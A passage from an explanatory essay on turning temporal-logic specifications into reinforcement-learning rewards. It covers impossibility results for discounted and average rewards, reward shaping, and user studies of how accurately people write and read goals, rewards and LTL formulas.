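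The nearest reward to the 5% limit is a penalty on the wet tile. If the penalty is high, the robot always stays dry and is a little slower than necessary, which the owner may never notice. If it is low, the robot always drives through the water. Neither reward includes the 5% figure, so a colleague who reads the code later can't recover the limit the owner had in mind.

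## When translating a specification into a reward changes what is optimal

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a goal, however long it takes, and can express this exactly as ◇goal. Route A always gets the robot there, in 50 steps. Route B takes 2 steps but succeeds only with probability 0.7, and a robot that fails on it gets stuck permanently. The formula ranks policies by their probability of success, so A is best.

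The obvious compiled reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A run that arrives at step $k$ is then worth $\gamma^k$, in the convention of Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. (The suitcase calculations used an exponent one lower, which changes both routes by the same factor.)

| Objective | Route A | Route B | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇goal | 1 | 0.7 | A |
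| Reward on arrival, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.08 | 0.63 | B |
| Reward on arrival, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.61 | 0.69 | B |
| Reward on arrival, $\gamma = 0.995$ | 0.78 | 0.69 | A |

The reward agrees with the formula only if

$$\gamma^{50} > 0.7\,\gamma^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > 0.7^{1/48} \approx 0.9926$$

This threshold depends on the environment. It would be 0.9993 if A took 500 steps, and 0.9998 if A took 50 steps and B succeeded 99% of the time. A designer can't calculate it without knowing the routes' lengths and chances of success. Raising the reward for arrival doesn't change which route is optimal, because it scales both values equally. A penalty for getting stuck can make A optimal, but at $\gamma = 0.95$ it has to exceed about 2 when B succeeds 70% of the time and about 90 when B succeeds 99% of the time.

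Many owners would accept some risk to save 48 steps, but ◇goal includes nothing about time. The discount factor therefore determines how much reliability is traded for speed, and nobody chose that tradeoff. With a discount factor of 0.95, B would be optimal under the discounted reward even if it succeeded only 9% of the time.

### Why no discounted reward works everywhere

Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from "eventually" to a discounted reward preserves optimality for all transition probabilities, even one that uses a reward machine with more memory. Their theorem assumes that the compiler knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities, and that it leaves the environment unchanged.

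A robot that can go through a door or wait for a lift illustrates the proof. In one building, the door always leads to the goal and the lift never comes, so a correct reward must favour the door by some margin. In a second building, the door almost always leads to the goal, and the lift is certain to come eventually but takes a very long time on average. Waiting is the better policy there because it succeeds with probability 1. But a discounted return depends almost entirely on the early steps, when a waiting robot almost certainly observes the same things in both buildings, so the reward still favours the door.

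Choosing a higher discount factor doesn't solve the problem. Whatever discount factor and rewards the compiler chooses, they fail for some slower lift and more reliable door. The proof doesn't rely on the reward machine having finitely many states, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. With small changes, it covers "always" as well.

The theorem does not cover a discount factor of exactly 1. With that factor, the expected return would equal the probability of arriving, so it would rank the two routes correctly. But the usual guarantees for learning from finitely many steps rely on discounting, so they would not apply.

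### Learning "eventually" from a finite number of trials

The standard guarantee of this kind is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must produce a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

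In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin show that the only LTL formulas that allow PAC (probably approximately correct) learning are the *finitary* ones, whose truth is settled after some fixed number of steps $H$. "Dry now and at the next step" is finitary. ◇goal is not, because a robot that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive, and □¬wet is not, because a robot that has stayed dry may still get wet.

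Their proof uses a pair of environments. In each, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment differs only in that the two actions swap roles. In either one, always choosing the right action reaches the goal with probability 1. Until the agent has left the waiting state at least once, though, it has no evidence about which action is right, so in at least one of the environments it fails at least half the time. The chance of seeing no such move in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, which gives

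$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a 10% failure rate, the agent needs at least 161 samples if $p = 0.01$ and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every $p$.

The argument extends to every other formula that isn't finitary, because each has some infinite run in which no finite prefix determines whether the formula holds. A robot that keeps returning to its dock satisfies □◇docked, but at any time it could stop returning and violate the formula. Yang and colleagues build their two environments around such a run. For the converse, they turn a finitary formula into a total reward over $H$ steps, for which existing algorithms have learning guarantees.

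This result does not apply to discounted rewards, for the same reason that they can be unfaithful to ◇goal. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and $p$ is one in ten thousand, even the right action is worth only about 0.002, because the goal is usually reached so late. Both actions are then within any reasonable tolerance of the optimal value, and the learner meets its guarantee without identifying which one leads to the trap.

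The impossibility results are about the worst case. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on the two-action environment with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The algorithms learned well when $p was large enough, but the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell. Alur and colleagues note that algorithms for LTL have worked in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible. For example, knowing the smallest non-zero transition probability is enough to restore a PAC guarantee.

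An author can also restore it by adding a deadline. "Reach the goal within 60 steps" is finitary and still ranks A above B. A deadline of 40 steps reverses the order, so the author again needs to know roughly how long the safe route takes. But she states the time limit explicitly and in steps, which are easier to judge than a discount factor.

Even if a translation preserves the optimal policies, an agent that learns a slightly suboptimal policy for the reward may do badly on the specification. Alur and colleagues call a translation *robust* if policies close enough to optimal for the reward are also close to optimal for the specification. They prove that no robust translation from "always" to discounted reward exists, even if the compiler may add states to the environment, as long as each step of the new environment takes at most one step in the original. A small change in the environment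 can change satisfaction probabilities abruptly, so two almost identical environments may need opposite policies. The compiler can't distinguish them and gives both the same reward, whose discounted return hardly differs between them.

### Rewards that are correct as a parameter nears 1

Several methods use ordinary learning algorithms but depend on a parameter that the user has to set high enough. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) translate the formula into an automaton. To satisfy the formula, a run must visit the automaton's accepting states infinitely often. After each such visit, the modified environment ends the run in a special final state with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the parameter the user sets. The agent maximises its chance of reaching that final state. A run that keeps visiting accepting states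 will eventually reach it, and one that makes only a few visits probably won't.

The formula □◇docked requires a policy to dock infinitely often. Suppose one policy docks 10 times and then gets stuck, so it never satisfies the formula, while a second has an even chance of docking forever or never docking. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the first policy reaches the final state with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, about 0.65, so the reward wrongly ranks it above the second, which scores 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the first policy's score drops to 0.10 and the reward ranks them correctly. But if the first policy docks 100 times before getting stuck, it scores 0.63 even with $\lambda = 0.99$, and the ranking is wrong again.

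*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors instead. In accepting states, the agent receives $1-\gamma_1$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_1$, so staying there forever is worth exactly 1. In all other states, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is $\gamma_2$, which is higher than $\gamma_1$. Route A is then worth $\gamma_2^{50}$ and route B is worth $0.7\,\gamma_2^2$, so A is worth more only if $\gamma_2$ is above 0.9926, the same threshold as before.

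For any given environment and formula, both methods are correct once their parameters are close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities. According to Alur and colleagues, a common practice is to pick a large default. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, states that the difficulty of setting these parameters can lead to suboptimal policies or inefficient learning, and derives better bounds for them. Setting them extremely close to 1 is safer for correctness, but rewards then arrive very rarely or the agent has to plan over a very long future.

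### Moving the discount into the logic

Another reply is to change the formula's meaning until a discounted reward can match it. Geometric LTL does this with operators that expire at random. In the discounted LTL studied by Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, every run gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict:

- $\Diamond_\lambda p$ is worth $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first becomes true at step $n$, and 0 if it never does.
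- $\Box_\lambda p$ is worth $1-\lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores.

PAC learning is possible for this logic. If all operators share one discount factor, a formula also compiles into a reward machine whose discounted return matches the formula's score. If the factors differ, the best policy may need infinite memory, and it is an open question whether an algorithm can always compute that policy from a known environment.

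On the two routes, $\Diamond_{0.95}\,goal$ is worth 0.08 for A and 0.63 for B, the same as under the reward at the start. The compiler now translates the formula correctly, but the formula itself gives B the higher value. The mismatch is now between the formula and what its author means by it, and the author has to realise that "eventually" now means "soon, even at some risk".

The effects of combinations of discounted operators can be harder to foresee. If the suitcase robot's owner writes $\Box_{0.9}\neg wet \wedge \Diamond_{0.9}\,delivered$, the wet run touches the water at step 5 and delivers at step 7, so it scores the lower of $1-0.9^5$ and $0.9^7$, which is 0.41. The dry run delivers at step 9 and scores $0.9^9$, or 0.39, so the robot would drive through the water. With a factor of 0.99, the wet run scores 0.05 and the dry run scores 0.91, so the robot would stay dry.

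### Average rewards

Limit-average rewards remove the preference for speed. For ◇goal, Alur and colleagues use a machine that outputs 0 until the robot arrives and 1 from then on. The steps before arrival don't affect the average over an infinite run, so A's expected average is 1 and B's is 0.7, the same as their chances of success. For "always", the machine outputs 1 until the first violation and 0 from then on. Both translations preserve optimality and need no parameter.

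The approach fails for □◇docked if the machine reads only labels. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever the robot is docked. A policy with a 90% chance of staying docked forever and a 10% chance of never docking has an average reward of 0.9 per step. A policy that is certain to dock at every hundredth step has an average of only 0.01, although it satisfies the formula with probability 1. The machine could keep giving reward for some steps after each docking, but with finitely many states it can count only up to a fixed number of steps, and a robot that docks less often than that still satisfies the formula. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that no machine that reads only labels works in every environment. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could succeed.

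Le and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that any *ω-regular* objective can be translated into a limit-average reward without changing which policies are optimal, using a reward machine with memory. ω-regular objectives are conditions on infinite runs, and they include every LTL formula. The machine needs memory because a single event doesn't affect a limit average. Even when the transition probabilities are known, a memoryless reward can't distinguish a car that visits a petrol station exactly once, as required, from a car that never goes.

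Their machine works as follows:

1. It tracks the automaton's state and remembers every transition that the agent has seen.
2. From these transitions it identifies sets of states in which the agent could stay forever while satisfying the formula, and fixes one action for each state in them.
3. It outputs 1 per step while the agent is in such a set and follows the fixed actions.
4. If the agent deviates, it outputs 0 until a new transition changes what is known about the environment.

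Without the fixed actions, an agent could stay inside a suitable set and collect rewards without ever visiting the state that matters. With them, no policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and for every policy, another has an average reward at least as high as the first policy's probability of satisfying it. The two objectives therefore have the same maximum, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfaction probability.

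The translation still doesn't preserve the full ranking of policies. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a desk through either a north or a south corridor, and the machine is fixed to reward only the north route. A robot that always goes south satisfies the formula with certainty but has an average reward of 0. This doesn't matter for an agent that finds the optimum, but an agent partway through training may receive no reward for behaviour that satisfies the formula.

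The machine can also be enormous. With 25 grid cells, four actions and a three-state automaton, there are 75 × 4 × 25 = 7,500 conceivable transitions, and the machine needs a separate state for every set of them that the agent might have seen. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a machine the size of the automaton is enough, even without knowing how likely they are. The proofs assume that there are finitely many states and that all of them are fully observable.

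Average rewards don't allow PAC learning either, so Le and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems to increasingly strict accuracy, with a discount factor of $1-1/k$ in round $k$. With probability 1, the policies it produces are all optimal from some round onwards. For the two routes, the discount factor first exceeds the threshold of 0.9926 in round 136, but a user who doesn't know the threshold can't tell when that round has passed.

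Palasamudram and colleagues criticise this method because its convergence depends on discount factors unrelated to the environment and because it came without an implementation. They drop the reward and learn to directly maximise the chance of reaching the goal. A PAC guarantee is possible when the smallest transition probability is known, so their algorithm guesses that probability, trying 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In each stage it estimates a model of the environment from samples and computes the best policy for that model. The tolerance and the failure probability also halve with each stage.

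Once the guess is low enough and the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, every successful stage produces an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. In the two-route example, the smallest probability and the gap are both 0.3, so the conditions hold from the second stage. The 50 steps of route A don't affect this, although they make each trial longer.

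Known conversions from LTL to reachability extend the method to other formulas. In the benchmarks, the method found optimal policies quickly. But users still don't know which stage is decisive, and they can no longer simply pass a reward to any standard learner.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Compilers often add intermediate rewards to make learning faster, which is another chance to change the optimum. The potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell avoids this because its additions cancel along a run. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives what remains after $T$ steps:

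$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Here $G$ is the original return and $G'$ is the shaped return. If the final potentials are zero, or if the potentials are bounded and the run is infinite, only the starting term remains, so shaping preserves the entire ranking of policies, not just the optimum.

The ranking of actions within a state also stays the same, because the best achievable value of each action changes from $Q^*(s,a)$ to $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$, which shifts all actions in that state equally. The choice of potential still affects how fast an agent learns. If $\Phi(s)$ equaled the best achievable return from each state, the best action would always have a value of 0 and every worse action a negative value, so the agent would hardly need to look ahead. Designers don't know that potential before the task has been solved, so they use estimates such as the distance to the goal.

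*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that going round in a circle can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes explain the theorem by saying that it cannot. If two places both have a potential of −10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that shuttles between them receives −9 + 10 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. A robot that goes straight from there to a final state with potential 0 also receives 10, all at once, so shuttling has no advantage.

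The condition on final states is easy to overlook. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the plain reward gives route A a value of 0.78 and route B a value of 0.69, so A is correctly optimal. Suppose a designer uses closeness to the goal as the potential, with 0 at the start, 1 at the goal and 0.9 at the place where robots on route B get stuck, and ends the episode at either place. If the designer doesn't reset the final potentials to zero, A is worth $0.995^{50} \times 2$, about 1.56, and B is worth $0.995^2 \times (0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0.9)$, about 1.65. The shaping has made B optimal by rewarding robots for getting stuck near the goal.

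Other kinds of shaping have no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or through a detour, and the added rewards favour the detour by 0.1 in total. In an environment where the direct route would be better by 0.05 without them, the added rewards reverse the choice. Potential differences always add the same total to both routes, so they can't change which one is better. Inkling's scaling and caps aren't potential differences, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

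An added reward without this protection may be harmless or even helpful in a particular environment. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a bonus of 0.05 for every step forward on route A raises its value from 0.08 to 0.95 and makes it the best route, as the formula requires. The bonus works only because the designer already knows which route is right. Potential-based shaping could not make route A the best, because it preserves the compiled reward's ranking of routes, including its mistakes.

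Later researchers have tried to allow more general advice without losing the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward on single steps into a potential-based one. In 2022, Paniz Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. Their own method reduces the added rewards to zero by the end of training.

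## How well people write and read specifications

Even a perfect compiler will produce the wrong reward if a formula doesn't mean what the person who wrote it thinks it means. The case for specification languages assumes that people get goals and formulas right more often than rewards, but only a few researchers have tested anything close to this. Their experiments so far show that people prefer the simpler notations, but have not shown that people make fewer mistakes with them.

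### Goals and rewards compared

Rani and colleagues asked non-experts to specify the same behaviours in both forms. They recruited 30 native English speakers online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen wrote objectives and the other 15 read them. The tasks involved the suitcase robot, a robot that stacks blocks, and a self-driving car that must transport a passenger and keep its battery charged.

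The writers watched a video of each behaviour and specified it as a goal and as a reward, in an order that varied between writers. For a goal, they selected from a list of six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". For a reward, they gave scores to pairs of facts and actions. For example, a score of 50 for "holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" gives the robot 50 points if it exits the task while holding the suitcase. Rani and colleagues compared each goal with the correct list of facts. For each reward, they calculated the best behaviour under that reward and checked it against the video.

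Each writer produced three goals and three rewards, which makes 45 of each:

| Result | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and minimal | 2 | 1 |
| Correct but overspecified | 6 | 16 |
| Correct but underspecified | – | 4 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 24 |
| Share correct | 17.8% | 46.7% |

The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true midway through the video but false at the end. Someone who watches the robot pick up the suitcase, carry it and put it down might list both "holding the suitcase" and "suitcase at the drop-off". But a goal describes the final state, so the robot would have to be still holding the suitcase when it has already put it down. In temporal logic, these writers probably meant ◇holding ∧ ◇delivered, but their goals meant ◇(holding ∧ delivered), which no run can satisfy.

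This habit does less harm in rewards, because points for holding the suitcase along the way needn't change the best behaviour. The harm was especially limited here because Rani and colleagues chose settings in which agents can't get stuck in loops, so no participant's intermediate rewards could make a robot circle for points as the bicycle agent did.

The gap in accuracy between goals and rewards was small or absent in two follow-up studies. In one, five people saw videos that highlighted when a fact became false. They got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In the other, 15 people specified only the suitcase task and gave scores only to facts, not to actions. They got 10 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right.

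Rani and colleagues conclude from the version without actions that actions helped people write rewards. Their numbers don't support this, because the share of correct rewards was higher without actions (67%) than in the main study (47%). The share of correct goals also rose, from 18% to 67%, even though the change they describe applied only to the rewards. With so few answers, these differences could come from the choice of task or from the participants. The low score for goals in the main study probably reflects how well people understood that notation more than any advantage of rewards.

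### How the answers were scored

Rani and colleagues scored incomplete answers unequally. They counted a reward as correct but underspecified if it made the behaviour in the video one of several equally good ones, but they counted a goal as incorrect if it left out a necessary fact.

This rule doesn't explain the gap in the main study. Without the four underspecified rewards, 17 of 45 (38%) would still be correct, twice the share for goals. Incomplete goals were also very rare. According to the text, 75% of the incorrect goals included wrong facts and "0.027%" left some out. The second figure is too small to be a percentage of 37 goals. It is probably a proportion representing a single goal, since 1/37 is 0.027.

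In the results table, however, Rani and colleagues label all the incorrect answers "Incorrect because gave subset". That label seems to fit one goal out of 37. People mostly put in too much, but a reader who looked only at the table would conclude that they leave out too much.

The correct answers were also mostly overspecified, at 16 of 21 in the main study and all of them in the follow-ups, although Rani and colleagues had expected underspecification to be more common. Like the storeroom penalty, such extra entries matter only when the environment changes, and none of these experiments changed it.

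### Preferred, but not more accurate

The writers preferred goals to rewards. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier to specify, and 11 found them more intuitive. They took 82 seconds on average to write a goal and 149 to write a reward. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand at 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards. In a three-person pilot, one participant said of the reward task, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this".

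The writers also rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. A higher rating seems to mean greater success, because the ratings rose to 17.3 and 15.4 among the readers, who did much better. The writers therefore felt more successful with goals, although only 18% of their goal answers were correct, compared with 47% of their reward answers. An owner who relied on that feeling would check her rewards but not her goals, where errors were more common.

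The readers saw a correct goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right in 42 of 45 cases with goals and 41 of 45 with rewards. Both scores are high partly because guessing would have been right a third of the time. The two forms did not differ significantly in mental demand or time, but 13 of the 15 readers said goals were easier.

Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Their tasks were simple and deterministic, and participants could easily go through every fact, which isn't possible in larger environments. They also suggest that the interface might explain the preference for goals, and that a better one could make rewards easier to use. Participants also described a behaviour they had just watched on video, while in practice an owner usually has no such video and has to think of situations that nobody has shown her.

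### Translating English into temporal logic

Temporal logic could have handled the midway facts, because it distinguishes "at some point" from "at the end". But it is difficult in other ways. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL and nobody in the audience noticed.

They first had 90 students write questions about LTL and answer one another's, which revealed where people disagreed. They then tested 57 students and 29 researchers in 2021, and 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. The students were taking a university course in applied logic and had practised temporal logic in class. The researchers had all met LTL before, and 22 of them worked in formal methods, the field that uses logic to verify systems. Most questions were about simple devices, such as a panel with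 a red, a green and a blue light.

| Share of wrong answers | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

The most frequent error in writing formulas was a missing "always". For example, one question described a red light that, every time it is on, goes off one step later and comes back on one step after that. The correct formula is

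$$\Box\big(Red \to (\bigcirc\neg Red \wedge \bigcirc\bigcirc Red)\big)$$

Without the □, the formula applies only if the red light is on at the first step, and it permits anything afterwards. Every question had at least one answer with this kind of omission.

The suitcase robot shows the effect of such a slip. If its owner writes ¬wet ∧ ◇delivered instead of □¬wet ∧ ◇delivered, the formula forbids wet floors only at the first moment. Even a correctly compiled reward, discounted as before, then gives the shorter run through the water a higher return.

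Another error came up even among researchers in formal methods. Asked to write that the red light is on in exactly one state, some people answered ◇(Red ∧ ○□¬Red). This requires the light to be on at some point and off forever afterwards, but the light may have flashed any number of times before. These writers seem to have read "eventually" as "the first time that". A correct version uses "until" to rule out earlier flashes:

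$$\neg Red \;\mathcal{U}\; (Red \wedge \bigcirc\Box\neg Red)$$

Half of the students tested in 2021 and nine of the eleven tested in 2022 misread "until", believing that its second condition need not ever come true. Someone with that belief would think a robot satisfies ¬wet U delivered by staying dry and never delivering anything. They could still write a correct formula, for example by adding an unnecessary ◇delivered to be safe. Greenman and colleagues found some answers like this, so their error rates probably understate how much people misunderstood.

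English keywords also caused trouble. The students in 2021 used a language called Electrum, which wrote the "next" operator as `after`. Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as though `after` joined two clauses as it does in English. Electrum accepted this because it silently inserted an "and" between the terms, which gave the formula a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state` for the following course, and the board that oversees the related language Alloy agreed to restrict the silent "and". Familiar words make a notation easier to start using, but people may assume the words keep their everyday meanings. Inkling's `drive` carries the same risk because its formula is much weaker than the English description.

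Some wrong answers came from a reasonable but unintended reading of the English rather than a misunderstanding of logic. In 2021, 18 answers followed such a reading, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean a change from off to on, so this explains at most 18 of about 134 wrong answers. The participants also had no tool for testing their formulas, though Greenman and colleagues argue that a tool would not catch everything, because a person can make the same mistake in the formula and in the system under test. Almost all the students came from one course at one university.

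### Later tests with students and researchers

A later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers from five groups. The British students and the researchers answered questions about finite runs, often alongside the same questions about infinite runs. The American students answered questions about ordinary LTL.

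| Group | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when describing formulas | Wrong when matching a formula to one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 British students, 2023 | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 25% | 16% | 3% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from a symposium on finite-run logic | 34% | 20% | 8% |
| 31 American students, after reading a textbook | 66% | 48% | 27% |
| 24 students in the same American course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% | 20% |

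The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The researchers may have done worse than the British students because of the test conditions. The students had just had a lecture on finite runs and did the test as homework. The researchers had no introduction to the subject and were given 15 minutes, though many finished later. Within every group, writing formulas was the hardest of these three tasks and matching them to a single run was the easiest.

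The test for finite runs included the charging dock problem, in which the researchers had to decide whether "always eventually" and "eventually always" mean the same thing on a finite run (they do). The researchers got 21% of their answers to this and similar equivalence questions wrong.

These findings have led to teaching tools, including the LTL tutor that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) present in *Eventually, Understanding*. Other researchers try to let users avoid writing formulas. For example, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that has people judge individual runs, the task on which they make the fewest errors, and infers a formula from their answers.

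### Judging whether a specification is safe

People also need to read specifications to approve them, and they have to decide whether every behaviour that satisfies the specification is acceptable, not just check one run. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can do this with signal temporal logic, which adds numerical comparisons and time windows to the operators of LTL. They had looked at 25 earlier papers that called formal specifications interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on people.

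Their 62 participants included 13 who were familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who stood still. Participants saw the starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
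- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Siu and colleagues showed participants the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. They paid participants for each correct answer and offered a bonus for the highest score.

On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three options would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%, more than the average. The comparison is slightly unfair to participants, because one who recognised a bad specification but chose the wrong reason also lost the point.

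Participants tended to approve specifications, so most of their answers were right for valid specifications and wrong for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same habit could keep an owner from noticing that an objective is underspecified. An owner who reads ◇delivered and pictures the robot on the dry route will approve the formula, although it also permits the wet route. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the 2021 and 2022 data from Greenman and colleagues and found a similar tendency among the students, who were better at recognising runs that satisfied a formula than runs that violated it.

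Participants liked the English translations of the formulas best, and several said that these were closer to natural language. But the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, though all of them were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy only modestly, and scores within the familiar group varied widely. People in that group were also very confident in their answers, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

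Siu and colleagues don't claim their percentages would hold for real robots. The game was new to everyone, mistakes cost participants only a small payment, and few people have training in checking specifications by hand. The team recommends showing example runs next to a specification and asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

Better training has not solved the problem so far. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, used active learning, in which students work on problems themselves. Accuracy was higher than in 2023, averaging 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points. But it did not differ significantly between three training conditions, so it is hard to credit the training for the improvement.

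Reorganising the formulas may be more promising. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, split a long formula into levels, so that a short formula at the top refers to subtasks defined below it. They report that users understood complex tasks more easily in this form than as one flat formula. In their example, robots first pick up and deliver item *a*, then fetch *b* and *c* in either order. With $s$ for an item's source and $t$ for its target, the levels are

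$$\text{top: } \Diamond(A \wedge \Diamond B \wedge \Diamond C) \qquad \text{below: } A = \Diamond(s_a \wedge \Diamond t_a),\quad B = \Diamond(s_b \wedge \Diamond t_b),\quad C = \Diamond(s_c \wedge \Diamond t_c)$$

The layered version is much easier to take in, but it can mislead. Under Luo and Liu's rules for combining levels, a robot may pick up *b* before it has delivered *a*, as long as it doesn't finish with *b* first. Their flat formula requires the robot to visit the source of *b* after *a* has arrived. A reader who understands "first *a*, then *b*" in the everyday sense could quickly approve the layered version and be wrong about what it allows.

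### How experts write rewards

Mistakes in goals and formulas matter less if handwritten rewards are just as bad. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning write rewards for a small task. Most were doctoral students, and the least experienced had passed a course that covered the subject in depth. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

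In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. The experts had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, which consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the algorithms on offer could learn the task from a simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the experts added something to it.

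Booth and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under each final reward for every placement of food and water. When these were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour. Only 47% still worked when they were as far apart as possible, so 53% of the experts had failed to express the task. One of them submitted these scores:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
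| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Under this reward, the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking, even though the ranking of situations looks sensible, with the best scored highest and the worst lowest. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. An agent that goes back and forth eats for about ten steps at 1 point each before thirst returns, walks nine thirsty steps to the water at −1 each, and walks back at 0.3 per step. That makes about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, even if it never becomes thirsty again on the way back. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step.

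Booth and colleagues identify the main cause of the invalid rewards as setting numbers by how good each situation is in itself. At some point, 83% of the experts did this. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the agent maximises the sum. People who write a goal or a formula don't have to choose such numbers, so they avoid this particular error.

Through trial and error, the experts also fitted their rewards to the algorithms they happened to use. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, one expert's discarded reward scored about 138,000 with DDQN, a common algorithm, and the final one scored about 1,000.

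A larger computer experiment by Booth and colleagues shows how this can happen. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). A designer who judges a reward by one training run is therefore also judging the algorithm and its settings.

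In both this study and the main study by Rani and colleagues, 47% of the rewards were correct. This doesn't show that experts are no better than novices, because the novices had to reproduce one run on a fixed map, while the experts' rewards had to work for every placement of food and water. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, and that it had an agreed measure of success, which many real tasks lack.

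### Goals that people make up themselves

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the participants' goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) let people invent their own in *Goals as reward-producing programs*. Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and each described a game that one person could play there and score. The researchers collected 98 games, including one in which the player throws a ball so that it bounces off a wall and back to them.

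Davidson and colleagues then translated each game into a program that calculates a score from a player's actions. The programs use operators such as "then" and "until" to describe what has to happen and in what order, and they state how many points it earns. They closely resemble the specification languages built on automata, and the researchers say the idea behind their interpreter draws on reward machines.

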